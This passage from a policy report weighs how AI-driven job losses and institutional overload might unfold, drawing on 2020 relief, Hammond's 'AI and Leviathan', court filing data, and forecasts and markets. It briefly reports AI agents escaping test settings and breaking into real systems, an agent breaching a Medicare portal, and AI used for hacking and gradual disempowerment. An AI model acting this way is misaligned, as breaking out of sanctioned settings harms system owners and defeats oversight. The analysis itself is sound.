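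The unemployment system did worse. Some states ran it on decades-old software, and new programs for the self-employed took them more than a month on average to start. Many people waited far longer. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud took at least $100 billion of the pandemic benefits. (AI could add to this by flooding the agencies with claims, a separate problem from the cost of benefits.)

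Even so, poverty fell during the worst job losses since the Depression. The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty rate, which counts taxes and government benefits, dropped from about 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020. The official rate, which leaves out the stimulus payments, rose by about a point.

The George Floyd protests took place in the same year, so relief payments don't prevent unrest that has another cause. Unemployment may have made the crowds larger, because more people had time to attend, or the money may have kept the crowds calmer. We can't tell from one country in one year. But unemployment of nearly 15% did not by itself cause a lasting breakdown of order.

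Some of this experience would carry over to AI layoffs. The Treasury has the bank details of most taxpayers and knows how to pay them. A $600 weekly supplement for 10 million people would cost $312 billion a year, roughly 1% of GDP, which the federal government could sustain for some time.

An AI shock would also lack other conditions that helped the 2020 response. In April 2020 about 18 million of the 23 million unemployed said their layoff was temporary, and most of them were right, so nobody had to decide what they should do in the long term. The policy was meant to pay people to stay home, so few worried that benefits would discourage work. Companies had not laid people off to raise profits, so there was less to argue about.

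Congress was also much slower the second time. The $600 supplement expired at the end of July, when unemployment was still 10.2%, and lawmakers didn't agree on a smaller replacement until late December. A permanent shock would need many such renewals. After 2008 Congress kept extending unemployment benefits, to as much as 99 weeks in some states, but it let the program lapse at the end of 2013, when millions of people were still long-term unemployed.

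A shock a little slower than the one in 2020 might therefore get a worse response. If unemployment rose by a quarter of a percentage point each month, it would go from 4% to 10% in two years without any week as alarming as those in March 2020. Lawmakers could spend a year of that time arguing about whether AI was the cause.

### Which kinds of help could arrive in time

The delays below are rough judgments, and they start only once Congress has passed a law.

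| Response | Delay before it helps | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments to every adult | 2–8 weeks | Congress continuing to pay |
| Larger and longer unemployment benefits | 1–3 months | State computer systems |
| Public jobs | 3 months–2 years | Useful work that needs little training |
| Wage insurance | 6–18 months | Other jobs to move into |
| Retraining | 1–3 years | Knowing which occupations will last |
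| Public stakes in AI companies | 2–5 years | The courts, and the companies' future value |

Broad cash payments are the quickest option but would be the most expensive to make permanent. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a universal basic income of $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion annually. That nearly equals all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. Payments lasting six months during a crisis would be a much smaller commitment and are more likely.

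Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job. The old Trade Adjustment Assistance program paid workers aged 50 or older half the difference between their former and new wages for up to two years, subject to limits. Without those limits, someone whose pay fell from $80,000 to $50,000 would get $15,000 a year. Because the money comes only with a new job, it encourages people to take one, and studies of the program found higher employment among those eligible. But Congress let the program's authorization lapse, so nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can claim it. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* estimates the cost of a related scheme for workers whom AI displaces. Such insurance would work well if displaced workers could move into other jobs, but would hardly help if there were no other jobs for them.

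Retraining has a mixed record. Research reviewed by Dynan and colleagues suggests that the better programs screen applicants, prepare them for occupations with strong local demand and support them throughout. Relative to GDP, American public spending on training and employment services is less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies, and Garekar quotes a Brookings scholar who says that the Trump administration has cut federal retraining programs. Fast AI progress also makes choosing a course risky, because a two-year program has to prepare people for the jobs that will exist when it finishes.

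The government could create public jobs faster than people might expect. In the winter of 1933–34, the Civil Works Administration put about four million people to work within roughly two months. Construction needs more skill and machinery now, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs in child care and elder care, which many families can't afford. In a survey they cite of 12,000 Americans, 39% preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31% preferred a universal payment for a world where machines do almost all paid work. It's unclear whether a laid-off financial analyst would accept such a job or be good at it.

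Public ownership of AI companies has backers on both sides of politics. Garekar reported that in June 2026 Trump was preparing to discuss government equity stakes with the companies' leaders. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would put 50% of the largest AI companies' stock into a public fund. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) cites estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and pay each American around $1,000 in its first year. OpenAI also wants a public wealth fund, with money from AI companies and government, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*.

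A $1,000 dividend doesn't replace a salary. The fund would need to hold more than $100 trillion to pay for the $15,000 basic income from the same 5% dividend. The fund makes more sense as a claim on future AI income. If AI companies come to earn a large part of the national income, the dividend grows with their earnings, and a later Congress would find it harder to abolish the fund than to cut a tax rate.

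The faster measures also need funding. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *The future of tax policy* that the main tax burden will have to move away from labor. Congress could raise existing taxes on corporations and capital gains fairly quickly. New taxes on AI itself would take longer, because lawmakers would first have to define what they are taxing. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that a tax on AI layoffs would miss a law firm that uses AI to hire fewer associates without laying anyone off. A token tax, like the one Amodei has suggested, would apply to units of AI use that each company defines and can redefine.

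Drafting these measures in advance would shorten the response more than choosing the perfect measure. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 RAND games about severe economic disruption from AI and describes the capabilities and playbooks that participants thought government would need before such a crisis. There is little sign of that work in Congress. Douglas Elmendorf, who headed the CBO from 2009 to 2015 and is one of the economists behind the four scenarios, thinks the conversation about fiscal policy is still missing in places, according to Columbia Gorge News.

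### Slowing AI to buy time

Government could also try to delay the shock. Dynan and colleagues note that some supporters of AI taxes want them partly for this reason, but in 2026 people in the industry began asking for a slower pace directly. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged Washington to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call.

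In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes a law that would make leading developers assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

If a company produces a much stronger model every six months, adding a wait of two or three months to each round would delay a capability due in two years, or four rounds, by 8 to 12 months. The delay would be shorter if the company did other useful work while it waited. If firms still took three to ten years after that to replace most routine office workers, the whole period of displacement would begin as much as a year later. A year is enough time to pass an unemployment insurance bill, but probably not to rebuild 50 state payment systems.

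Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that its rules would protect the leading companies from competitors. Amodei's company, Anthropic, could certainly afford outside testing more easily than a start-up could. But the waiting period would bind the leading companies, including Anthropic.

Foreign competition is a harder problem because an American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. If their models caught up during the delay, employers could buy those instead. The July letter asked for an international effort partly for that reason, but agreeing on one and checking compliance could take longer than the intended delay.

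Slowing frontier AI development may also fail to protect jobs. The proposals mainly address the danger of AI that improves itself faster than people can check it. They wouldn't restrict models already on sale, so a firm that had spent 2026 connecting those models to its records could keep cutting staff during the slowdown.

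## Whether AI could overwhelm government institutions directly

Even if a slowdown protected every job, AI could still strain government. AI makes it easier to sue, complain, hide income and organize, and public offices have to respond. Samuel Hammond makes the fullest version of this argument in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay series. "Leviathan" was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace.

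### Why cheaper information could weaken a state

Hammond begins by imagining that everyone suddenly had cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could get used to nudity, or they could wear lead underwear and rebuild their houses, or the government could ban the glasses and inspect everyone for them. They couldn't carry on as before, because each person gains from owning the glasses even if everyone would prefer a world without them. Hammond thinks AI is close to literally giving people this ability, since it can already locate people in a room from how they disturb a Wi-Fi signal.

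The second essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series explains what this has to do with the size of government:

1. Companies exist partly because finding, bargaining with and monitoring outside contractors is expensive. The economist Ronald Coase called these transaction costs.
2. Governments exist partly for the same reason. A factory and its neighbors could negotiate over every puff of smoke, but taxing the pollution is cheaper.
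3. The best size for a government therefore depends on technology. Hammond cites research on the years 1817 to 1905, when railroads and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials and the federal bureaucracy grew.
4. AI lowers these costs for everyone, but constitutional rights limit how government can use it, and private companies adopt it faster. Government becomes weaker relative to the rest of society.

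His example of the last step is Uber. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and a private company's ratings and rules replaced much of the work of a public commission.

The railroad research fits the third step but makes the fourth less certain, because cheaper monitoring made government bigger in that case. The argument depends on the private sector staying well ahead of government.

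Hammond also borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where state and society are about equally strong. If the state is too strong, the result is despotism, and if it is too weak, nobody can protect people from each other. AI could upset this balance in either direction, or in one and then the other if a period of disorder frightens citizens into demanding mass surveillance. In a later paper, Bullock and colleagues, including Hammond, call the two dangers the "despotic" and the "absent" Leviathan.

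### Hammond's timeline

The third essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series gives dates for a default future in which the US government changes little or not at all. Hammond calls this conditional forecast "informed speculation".

| Years | Technology and economy | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–27 | Most online content is synthetic; AI automates routine work in large companies; AI agents leak onto the internet and spread malware | Countries rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications |
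| 2028–31 | Human-level AI becomes possible by 2029; office workers lose jobs; energy and capital limit growth | AI-written lobbying floods a panicking Congress, which regulates the leading AI companies |
| 2032–35 | Three people can build a company worth billions | AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts; agencies lose track of the economy; tax audits collapse |
| 2036–39 | General-purpose robots spread | Families leave public schools; neighborhoods run their own surveillance; contractors take over federal functions |
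| 2040 onward | Goods are abundant, but land and capital are scarce | Cities become company towns; the military turns to threats at home |

In the last stage of Hammond's timeline, only a scattering of well-run enclaves keeps America from being a failed state. This outcome is at least Level 2 and comes about 17 years after he wrote. His timeline is therefore too slow to fit the short-horizon view, but it leaves much less time to adapt than most versions of the long-horizon view.

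*Ninety-five theses on AI* (Hammond, 2024) says that even in the best case, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is likely to bring "state collapse / regime change". It adds that the spread of AI agents with roughly human-level planning would probably be enough to destabilize most American institutions.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the theses one by one and agreed with both of these, but he disagreed about the remedy. Hammond thinks Congress must become as productive as it was under Franklin Roosevelt. Mowshowitz thinks it can't, and that it should get a few big things right and let the rest of government react without it. Hammond also thinks technological unemployment is possible only if market capitalism collapses. Mowshowitz disagrees because, like Amodei, he thinks AI could take the replacement jobs too.

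The slash in Hammond's thesis joins two very different outcomes. In *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast interview recorded during the 2025 debate over Trump's tax bill, he described the presidencies of Lincoln and Roosevelt as "refoundings" of the American government and saw the Trump administration as attempting another. If the New Deal counts as a regime change, the thesis could come true without the country leaving Level 1, but Lincoln's refounding took a civil war. Mowshowitz's agreement with the thesis doesn't settle which kind of change to expect.

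### How the predictions have fared

The first stage of the timeline has a year left to run. A few items from later stages have already begun.

| Prediction | Hammond's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| News media and Hollywood lead the fight against AI | 2024–27 | On time |
| The vast majority of online content is synthetic | 2024–27 | Not established |
| AI automates routine company work | 2024–27 | On time |
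| Job cuts resemble those of the late 1990s | 2024–27 | Not so far |
| AI agents leak out and spread malware | 2024–27 | Partly |
| Governments nationalize computing and telecommunications | 2024–27 | Not in the United States |
| Websites shut out bots | 2024–27 | On time |
| Science speeds up | 2024–27 | On time |
| Developers can't build data centers fast enough | 2028–31 | Early |
| AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts | 2032–35 | Growth began early; courts still function |
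| Tax audits collapse | 2032–35 | Early, but for other reasons |

Some of these predictions are easy to judge. Hollywood writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when the essays came out, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI that December. Hammond didn't foresee that data centers would provoke a larger revolt than copyright. On synthetic content, the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new English-language web articles by the spring of 2025. That is a large share but not the vast majority, and the estimate leaves out video and private messages. On bots, the internet company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in 2025.

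The malware prediction is harder to score. Hammond compared the malware he predicted to the Morris worm, which copied itself onto about a tenth of the computers on the internet in 1988. AI agents did escape controlled settings in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). These agents broke into particular targets and did not spread from computer to computer as the worm did, but Hammond was right that agents would escape before anyone could reliably contain them.

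The predictions about technology have mostly done better than those about government. The federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, far short of nationalizing the industry. The audit prediction shows that a forecast can come true for the wrong reason. The Government Accountability Office found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited 0.9% of individual returns for tax year 2010 and 0.25% for 2019, years before AI tax accountants, because Congress had cut its budget. The IRS then lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025. These cuts, which AI did not cause, would make the agency easier for AI to overwhelm.

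### What the court records show

Courts provide the best measurements of overload, because they record every filing and can't refuse to hear cases. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases since 2005, excluding prisoners' suits and mass litigation. For nearly two decades, people without lawyers filed about 11% of these cases, even through the Great Recession. In fiscal year 2025 they filed 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023.

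Everyone got access to AI at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. But the pattern of filings is consistent with that explanation. Nearly all of the increase comes from people bringing suits without a lawyer, while the number defending themselves without one fell slightly. The increase is concentrated in cases that mainly require a clear written account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes, and is almost absent from patent and securities fraud cases. All but six states had more self-represented filings in fiscal 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, with one false alarm among 800 older documents.

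A second analysis of the federal records, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), finds almost the same rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, and it survives adjustments for earlier trends. ("Pro se" is the legal term for representing yourself.)

Each case also generates more work. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and hearing dates) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, and the rest of the growth came from having about 1.9 times as many cases (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58).

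That sounds overwhelming until you compare it with everything else a court does. If self-represented cases used to produce 11% of all entries, in line with their share of filings, a 158% increase adds about 17% to the court's total. Whether 17% matters depends on how busy the court already was. In the simplest model of a queue, with cases arriving at random, the average wait relative to the time it takes to handle one case is

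$$\frac{W}{S} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where *W* is the wait, *S* the handling time and ρ the share of the court's capacity in use. At 80% of capacity, a case waits 4 times as long as it takes to handle. Add 17% more work and the court is at about 94%, where the wait is nearly 15 times the handling time. Above 100%, the backlog grows without limit. A court can therefore look fine for years and then clog quickly.

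Federal courts hadn't clogged by the end of 2025. Shah and Levy find that the share of self-represented cases resolved within 180 days was about the same as before the pandemic. Either the courts had spare capacity or judges and clerks were spending less time on each filing, but the data don't show which.

Self-represented filings grew by 32% in fiscal 2025. If they kept growing at that rate while other filings stayed flat, they would reach about 165,000 in 2030, and total filings would be about 50% higher than in 2025. Without many more judges or much faster procedures, courts would become overloaded when Hammond predicted or a little earlier.

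Growth in self-represented lawsuits could slow if people learn that they rarely succeed. Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, and MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that AI hasn't clearly helped. But Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, points out that people never pursue most of their legal claims because doing so costs too much. There are therefore far more possible lawsuits than filed ones, and many of the unfiled claims are justified.

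State courts handle more than 90% of civil cases and are easier to file in than federal courts, so they may be under more pressure. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in over a third of civil suits filed in 2026 in two Bay Area counties, excluding debt collection. Many of those people would have sued anyway, so this figure measures AI use, not overload. Panelists cited in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings and delays in eight of ten state hearings, though much of that backlog predates ChatGPT.

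Lawyers using AI also add to the courts' workload. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three Florida appeals judges criticized an attorney in September 2026 for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments". According to the headline, such filings threatened the courts' ability to function. Level 2 would require courts to stop working for weeks, and nothing in the federal data is close to that.

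### Comments, complaints and records requests

Other public offices have received floods of paperwork without advanced AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how activists sent local election offices so many records requests after the 2020 election that staff in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to leave election work to search for documents. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, and it still repealed the rules on schedule. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student.

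The FCC case suggests that an agency can survive a flood of comments by ignoring most of them, but this is harder when the law entitles each applicant to an answer. A benefits office, for example, can't throw out 80% of its appeals. British public bodies are already struggling with what TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* calls "AI clog", a pile-up of complaints written with AI.

Offices under this pressure tend to add obstacles, such as complicated forms or fees for faster service. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that these obstacles keep out people with little time or money more effectively than they keep out organized groups. The office keeps running, but fewer people can use it, and the people shut out may be those who have just lost their jobs.

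### How good is the printing press analogy?

Hammond expects AI to be at least as destabilizing as the printing press, which he says helped cause the English Civil War. The obvious objection is that Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Germany by about 1450, but the war didn't begin until 1642. If AI took as long, the upheaval would come in the 2210s.

He replies that we should count from when printing became widespread, not from its invention. The King James Bible appeared in 1611, only about 30 years before the war. Printing let dissenters find each other and made everyone more aware of neighbors who thought differently. When controls on the press broke down, the arguments escalated within a few years. He also expects the AI transition to be "much more compressed in time".

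The reply deals with the delay but raises a problem about cause and effect. Parliament was already in a severe quarrel with the king when it abolished the court that enforced censorship in 1641, and presses then printed several times as many titles as before. So the political crisis helped cause the surge in printing, as well as the other way round. (Hammond dates the collapse of controls to 1643, but that was the year Parliament brought licensing back.) Venice is a counterexample, since it was Europe's leading center of printing around 1500 and its republic lasted until Napoleon ended it in 1797.

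Hammond also uses a more recent comparison, the internet. The Arab uprisings of 2011 came 20 years after the first public website and seven years after Facebook. Adding those delays to ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2042, which is close to Hammond's date, and 2029, which fits the short-horizon view, so the analogy supports both timelines. It is also an imperfect guide to the United States, because the governments that fell were autocracies that people couldn't vote out, and Hammond says the weaker states failed.

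### Government with AI of its own

Courts and agencies can use AI to read AI-written documents. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that American courts already use AI for administrative and judicial tasks. Stanford researchers have built a tool that searched 500 million words of state law for obsolete requirements, and several states and cities are using it to cut their paperwork, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026).

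Hammond wants much more of this, but he doubts it will happen fast enough. In the podcast interview, he said that staff at the Department of Health and Human Services couldn't share files with each other because their offices used different systems. Many congressional offices were using ChatGPT in violation of their own guidelines. The law is the deeper obstacle, because only Congress can change it. The Food and Drug Administration could give every reviewer an AI assistant and still have to require three phases of human trials. AI triage also carries a risk, since a biased filter could silence some applicants and favor others, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out.

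Defenders may fare better against attackers than Hammond feared. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Software has holes partly because fixing them takes programmers away from new features, and AI makes both tasks less work. A city hall that can't afford security staff could have an AI agent install updates and watch its network all night.

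Barak adds that attackers may adopt AI first, and so far they seem to have done so. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 targets, including government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in attacks since September. But the Centre also said that ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. The danger is therefore greatest for offices that don't follow such practice, including many local governments.

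Courts don't have the same advantage as network defenders. A defendant can use AI to answer an AI-written complaint, but then the judge has two long documents to read, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

Barak also observes that Congress and the courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive branch. If that continues, the White House could use AI to act much faster than the institutions that are supposed to check it. He worries about AI tax agents that would go after a president's opponents and never leak, object or resign. In that case, the country would leave the narrow corridor on the despotic side. Given the loss of checks and balances that V-Dem has already recorded, this route to Level 3 looks at least as plausible for the United States as Hammond's company towns.

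### Losing influence by degrees

Some researchers expect people to lose control over the economy, culture and government gradually, through many small decisions to let AI do the work. Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. Nobody has to seize power for it to happen, and each decision can be sensible on its own.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how AI could gradually overwhelm government institutions. Officials focus on visible crises and hand more decisions to AI because people are slow. Experts leave or lose their skills, so fewer people can tell when the AI is wrong, and the AI keeps pursuing goals that were written down years earlier. In the paper's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with measures such as a right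 to contest decisions. These figures come from a theoretical model, not from observed governments, so the sequence of events deserves more attention than the dates. They also count from when AGI is already in use. If that happened in 2030, the point of no return would come between 2045 and 2065.

Hammond describes a government that fails because it adopts too little AI, while Sahoo describes one that fails because it depends on AI too much. A measure that prevents one failure can cause the other. AI judges could clear an overloaded court's backlog within months, but after 20 years there might be few human judges left who could review their work. Sahoo proposes deliberately keeping some decisions slow and made by humans, which would leave the backlog in place.

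The failure Sahoo describes would also be harder to notice than courts no longer hearing cases. Citizens would still vote, legislators would still pass budgets and benefits might arrive faster than ever, so none of the markers for Level 2 or Level 3 would have to appear.

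## Surveys, prediction markets and a combined estimate

Hammond and Sahoo give dates for institutional failure but no probabilities. Economists, forecasting sites and betting markets give probabilities, mostly for growth, jobs and unemployment. Their forecasts go no further than job loss, so any estimate of radical disruption has to account separately for the political steps between job loss and disruption.

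### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. Only 35% of the economists were from North America, so Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by region and experience.

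Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day; unload the dishwasher in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
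| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks | 14.0% |

They then forecast the economy with all their uncertainty about AI included, and again on the assumption that each of the three scenarios comes true. These are the economists' medians, overall and for the rapid scenario:

| | Around 2025 | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
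|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance, but their overall forecasts stay close to recent trends. Their most common explanation was that earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Labor force participation had already fallen to 61.8% by November 2026, which is half the decline they expected by 2030, although retirements and new population estimates probably explain much of that drop.

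Even the rapid scenario looks mild next to Amodei's warning. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050, or 400,000 a year if the losses are even. But the economists were much less sure about this scenario. The median economist's 80% interval for labor force participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts, they found about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% in this scenario. At 45%, the labor force would have nearly 47 million fewer people than at today's rate. Economists gave the rapid scenario itself a 14% chance, so it adds about 2 percentage points to their overall odds of participation below 45%.

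The economists also predicted how six policies would work. In the rapid scenario, they expected retraining to raise participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point and a federal job guarantee to raise it by 2. They expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by 2, and better unemployment insurance to leave it unchanged. Of the economists, 72% supported retraining. Only 14% supported the job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

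These forecasts are a poor guide to which policy would prevent unrest. A basic income could lower labor force participation and still keep laid-off people from losing their homes. Some economists supported better unemployment insurance as a social stabilizer even though they didn't expect it to raise growth.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Two economists could disagree about AI's effects because they expect different AI, or because they expect different consequences from the same AI. Karger and colleagues separated these with the law of total variance. For an outcome *Y* and a scenario *S*,

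$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]\big)$$

The first term measures how much the outcome varies within a scenario, and the second how much the average outcome differs between scenarios. They compared the rapid scenario with the other two combined, then split each term into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement among them. For labor force participation in 2050, the shares are:

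| | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement among economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 57% | 40% |
| Between scenarios | 3.5% | 0.2% |

Nearly all the disagreement is in the top row. Economists who assume the same AI progress still disagree widely about how many people will be working.

The scenarios matter little partly because economists thought rapid progress unlikely, but mainly because forecast participation differs little between them. The medians imply a gap of about 4 points between the rapid scenario and the others. Even if economists had given the rapid scenario a 50% chance instead of 14%, a gap that size would explain only about 8% of the variance.

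The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion, that people disagree about the AI, not the economics. Each conclusion could be right for a different group. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have interpreted "rapid" differently, and that the study's scenarios may leave out the most extreme expectations in the AI industry.

They did not ask about unrest or government failure. The closest question was about life satisfaction, which economists expected to fall from 6.7 to 6.5 on a ten-point scale in the rapid scenario. Unrest came up only in the written explanations. In a summary of the survey, Karger and colleagues report that some economists mentioned "societal unrest or collapse" as a reason growth might be lower than expected. Some respondents who expected the fastest growth thought the United States might no longer exist.

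### Bets on 10% unemployment

Forecasting sites give much higher odds of mass unemployment than economists do. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability, and forecasters compete for accuracy rankings instead of staking money. Around the autumn of 2025, 51 of them gave a 55% chance to a question by the user txmerritt (2023), *Will the US unemployment rate reach 10% before 2031?*

Traders do stake money on the exchange Kalshi. In spring 2026 its last trades implied a 35% chance that unemployment would exceed 10%, a 19% chance that it would exceed 15% and a 10% chance that it would exceed 20%, according to Octagon AI, a site that analyzes such markets. Each contract pays out if the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a headline rate above its threshold at any point between June 2025 and January 2030. In the economists' forecasts for 2030, 10% unemployment is about two standard deviations above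 the median, which implies a chance of a few percent.

Part of the gap comes from the rules, because an ordinary recession would count. Unemployment has reached 10% in three slumps since 1980 (1982, 2009 and 2020), and AI caused none of them. At that rate, the chance of another within four years is about 23%. The exact wording also matters. Unemployment peaked at exactly 10.0% in 2009, which would satisfy a question about reaching 10% but not a contract on exceeding it.

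Thin trading makes the extreme prices unreliable. A bet on unemployment above 20% cost 13 cents and a bet against it cost 98 cents, with each paying a dollar if it won. Those prices are consistent with any probability from 2% to 13%.

Metaculus forecasts also conflict with each other. The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* covers a range of outcomes instead of one threshold. On December 5, 2026, its forecasters expected employment in 2030 to be 0.9% below its 2025 level, with a one-in-four chance of a fall of 6.2% or more. A 6.2% fall is about 10 million jobs, and if everyone affected kept looking for work, unemployment would be almost exactly 10%. This forecast therefore implies at most about a one-in-four chance of 10% unemployment in 2030. Temporary spikes in unemployment before 2030 and a year of better news could explain some of the difference from 55%.

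Forecasts of graduate unemployment are also inconsistent. In Metaculus' *Will the unemployment rate for recent college graduates in the United States* (2025), 44 forecasters gave a 33% chance that the rate would reach 20% for three months before 2030. The December 2026 forecast gives only a 25% chance that unemployment among new graduates will exceed 11.7% in 2030.

The answers to these questions are not adequate forecasts of radical disruption. Unemployment in April 2020 would have triggered payouts on Kalshi's 10% and 12% contracts, yet the country stayed mostly at Level 1. Better questions would be, for example, whether the federal government will fail to pay Social Security benefits for four weeks before 2036, or whether troops will be deployed against unrest in 15 states for three months. Someone would still have to judge whether AI was the cause. Betting markets have a further problem,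 because a trader who correctly bets on the collapse of the government may not be able to collect the winnings.

### How forecasters did in 2026

Forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. In August and September 2025, 277 of them estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem (LEAP, 2025). Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The panel's figure for 2030 was 20%, as Bazir reports.

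AI solved one less than a year later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for how fluids flow. A second followed on November 20, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations behind the proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day.

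One surprise doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated, since one in five events with a 20% chance should happen. The timing is stronger evidence. If the experts had spread their 20% evenly over the years to the end of 2030, the first year would have had a chance of only about 4%. Metaculus forecasters did better. In November 2025 they gave 38% to a question by the user isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

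Another LEAP result is harder to interpret. *Introducing LEAP* presents a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, as the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out. A respondent who was certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and that most would choose something slower would also answer 23%.

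Traders made the opposite mistake about jobs. Early in 2026, Kalshi prices implied a 37% chance that unemployment would exceed 5% that year and a 17% chance that it would exceed 6%, according to the website *AI Employment Futures*. The average forecast for December in a mid-year panel survey by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) was closer, at about 4.4%. Unemployment was 4.0% in November.

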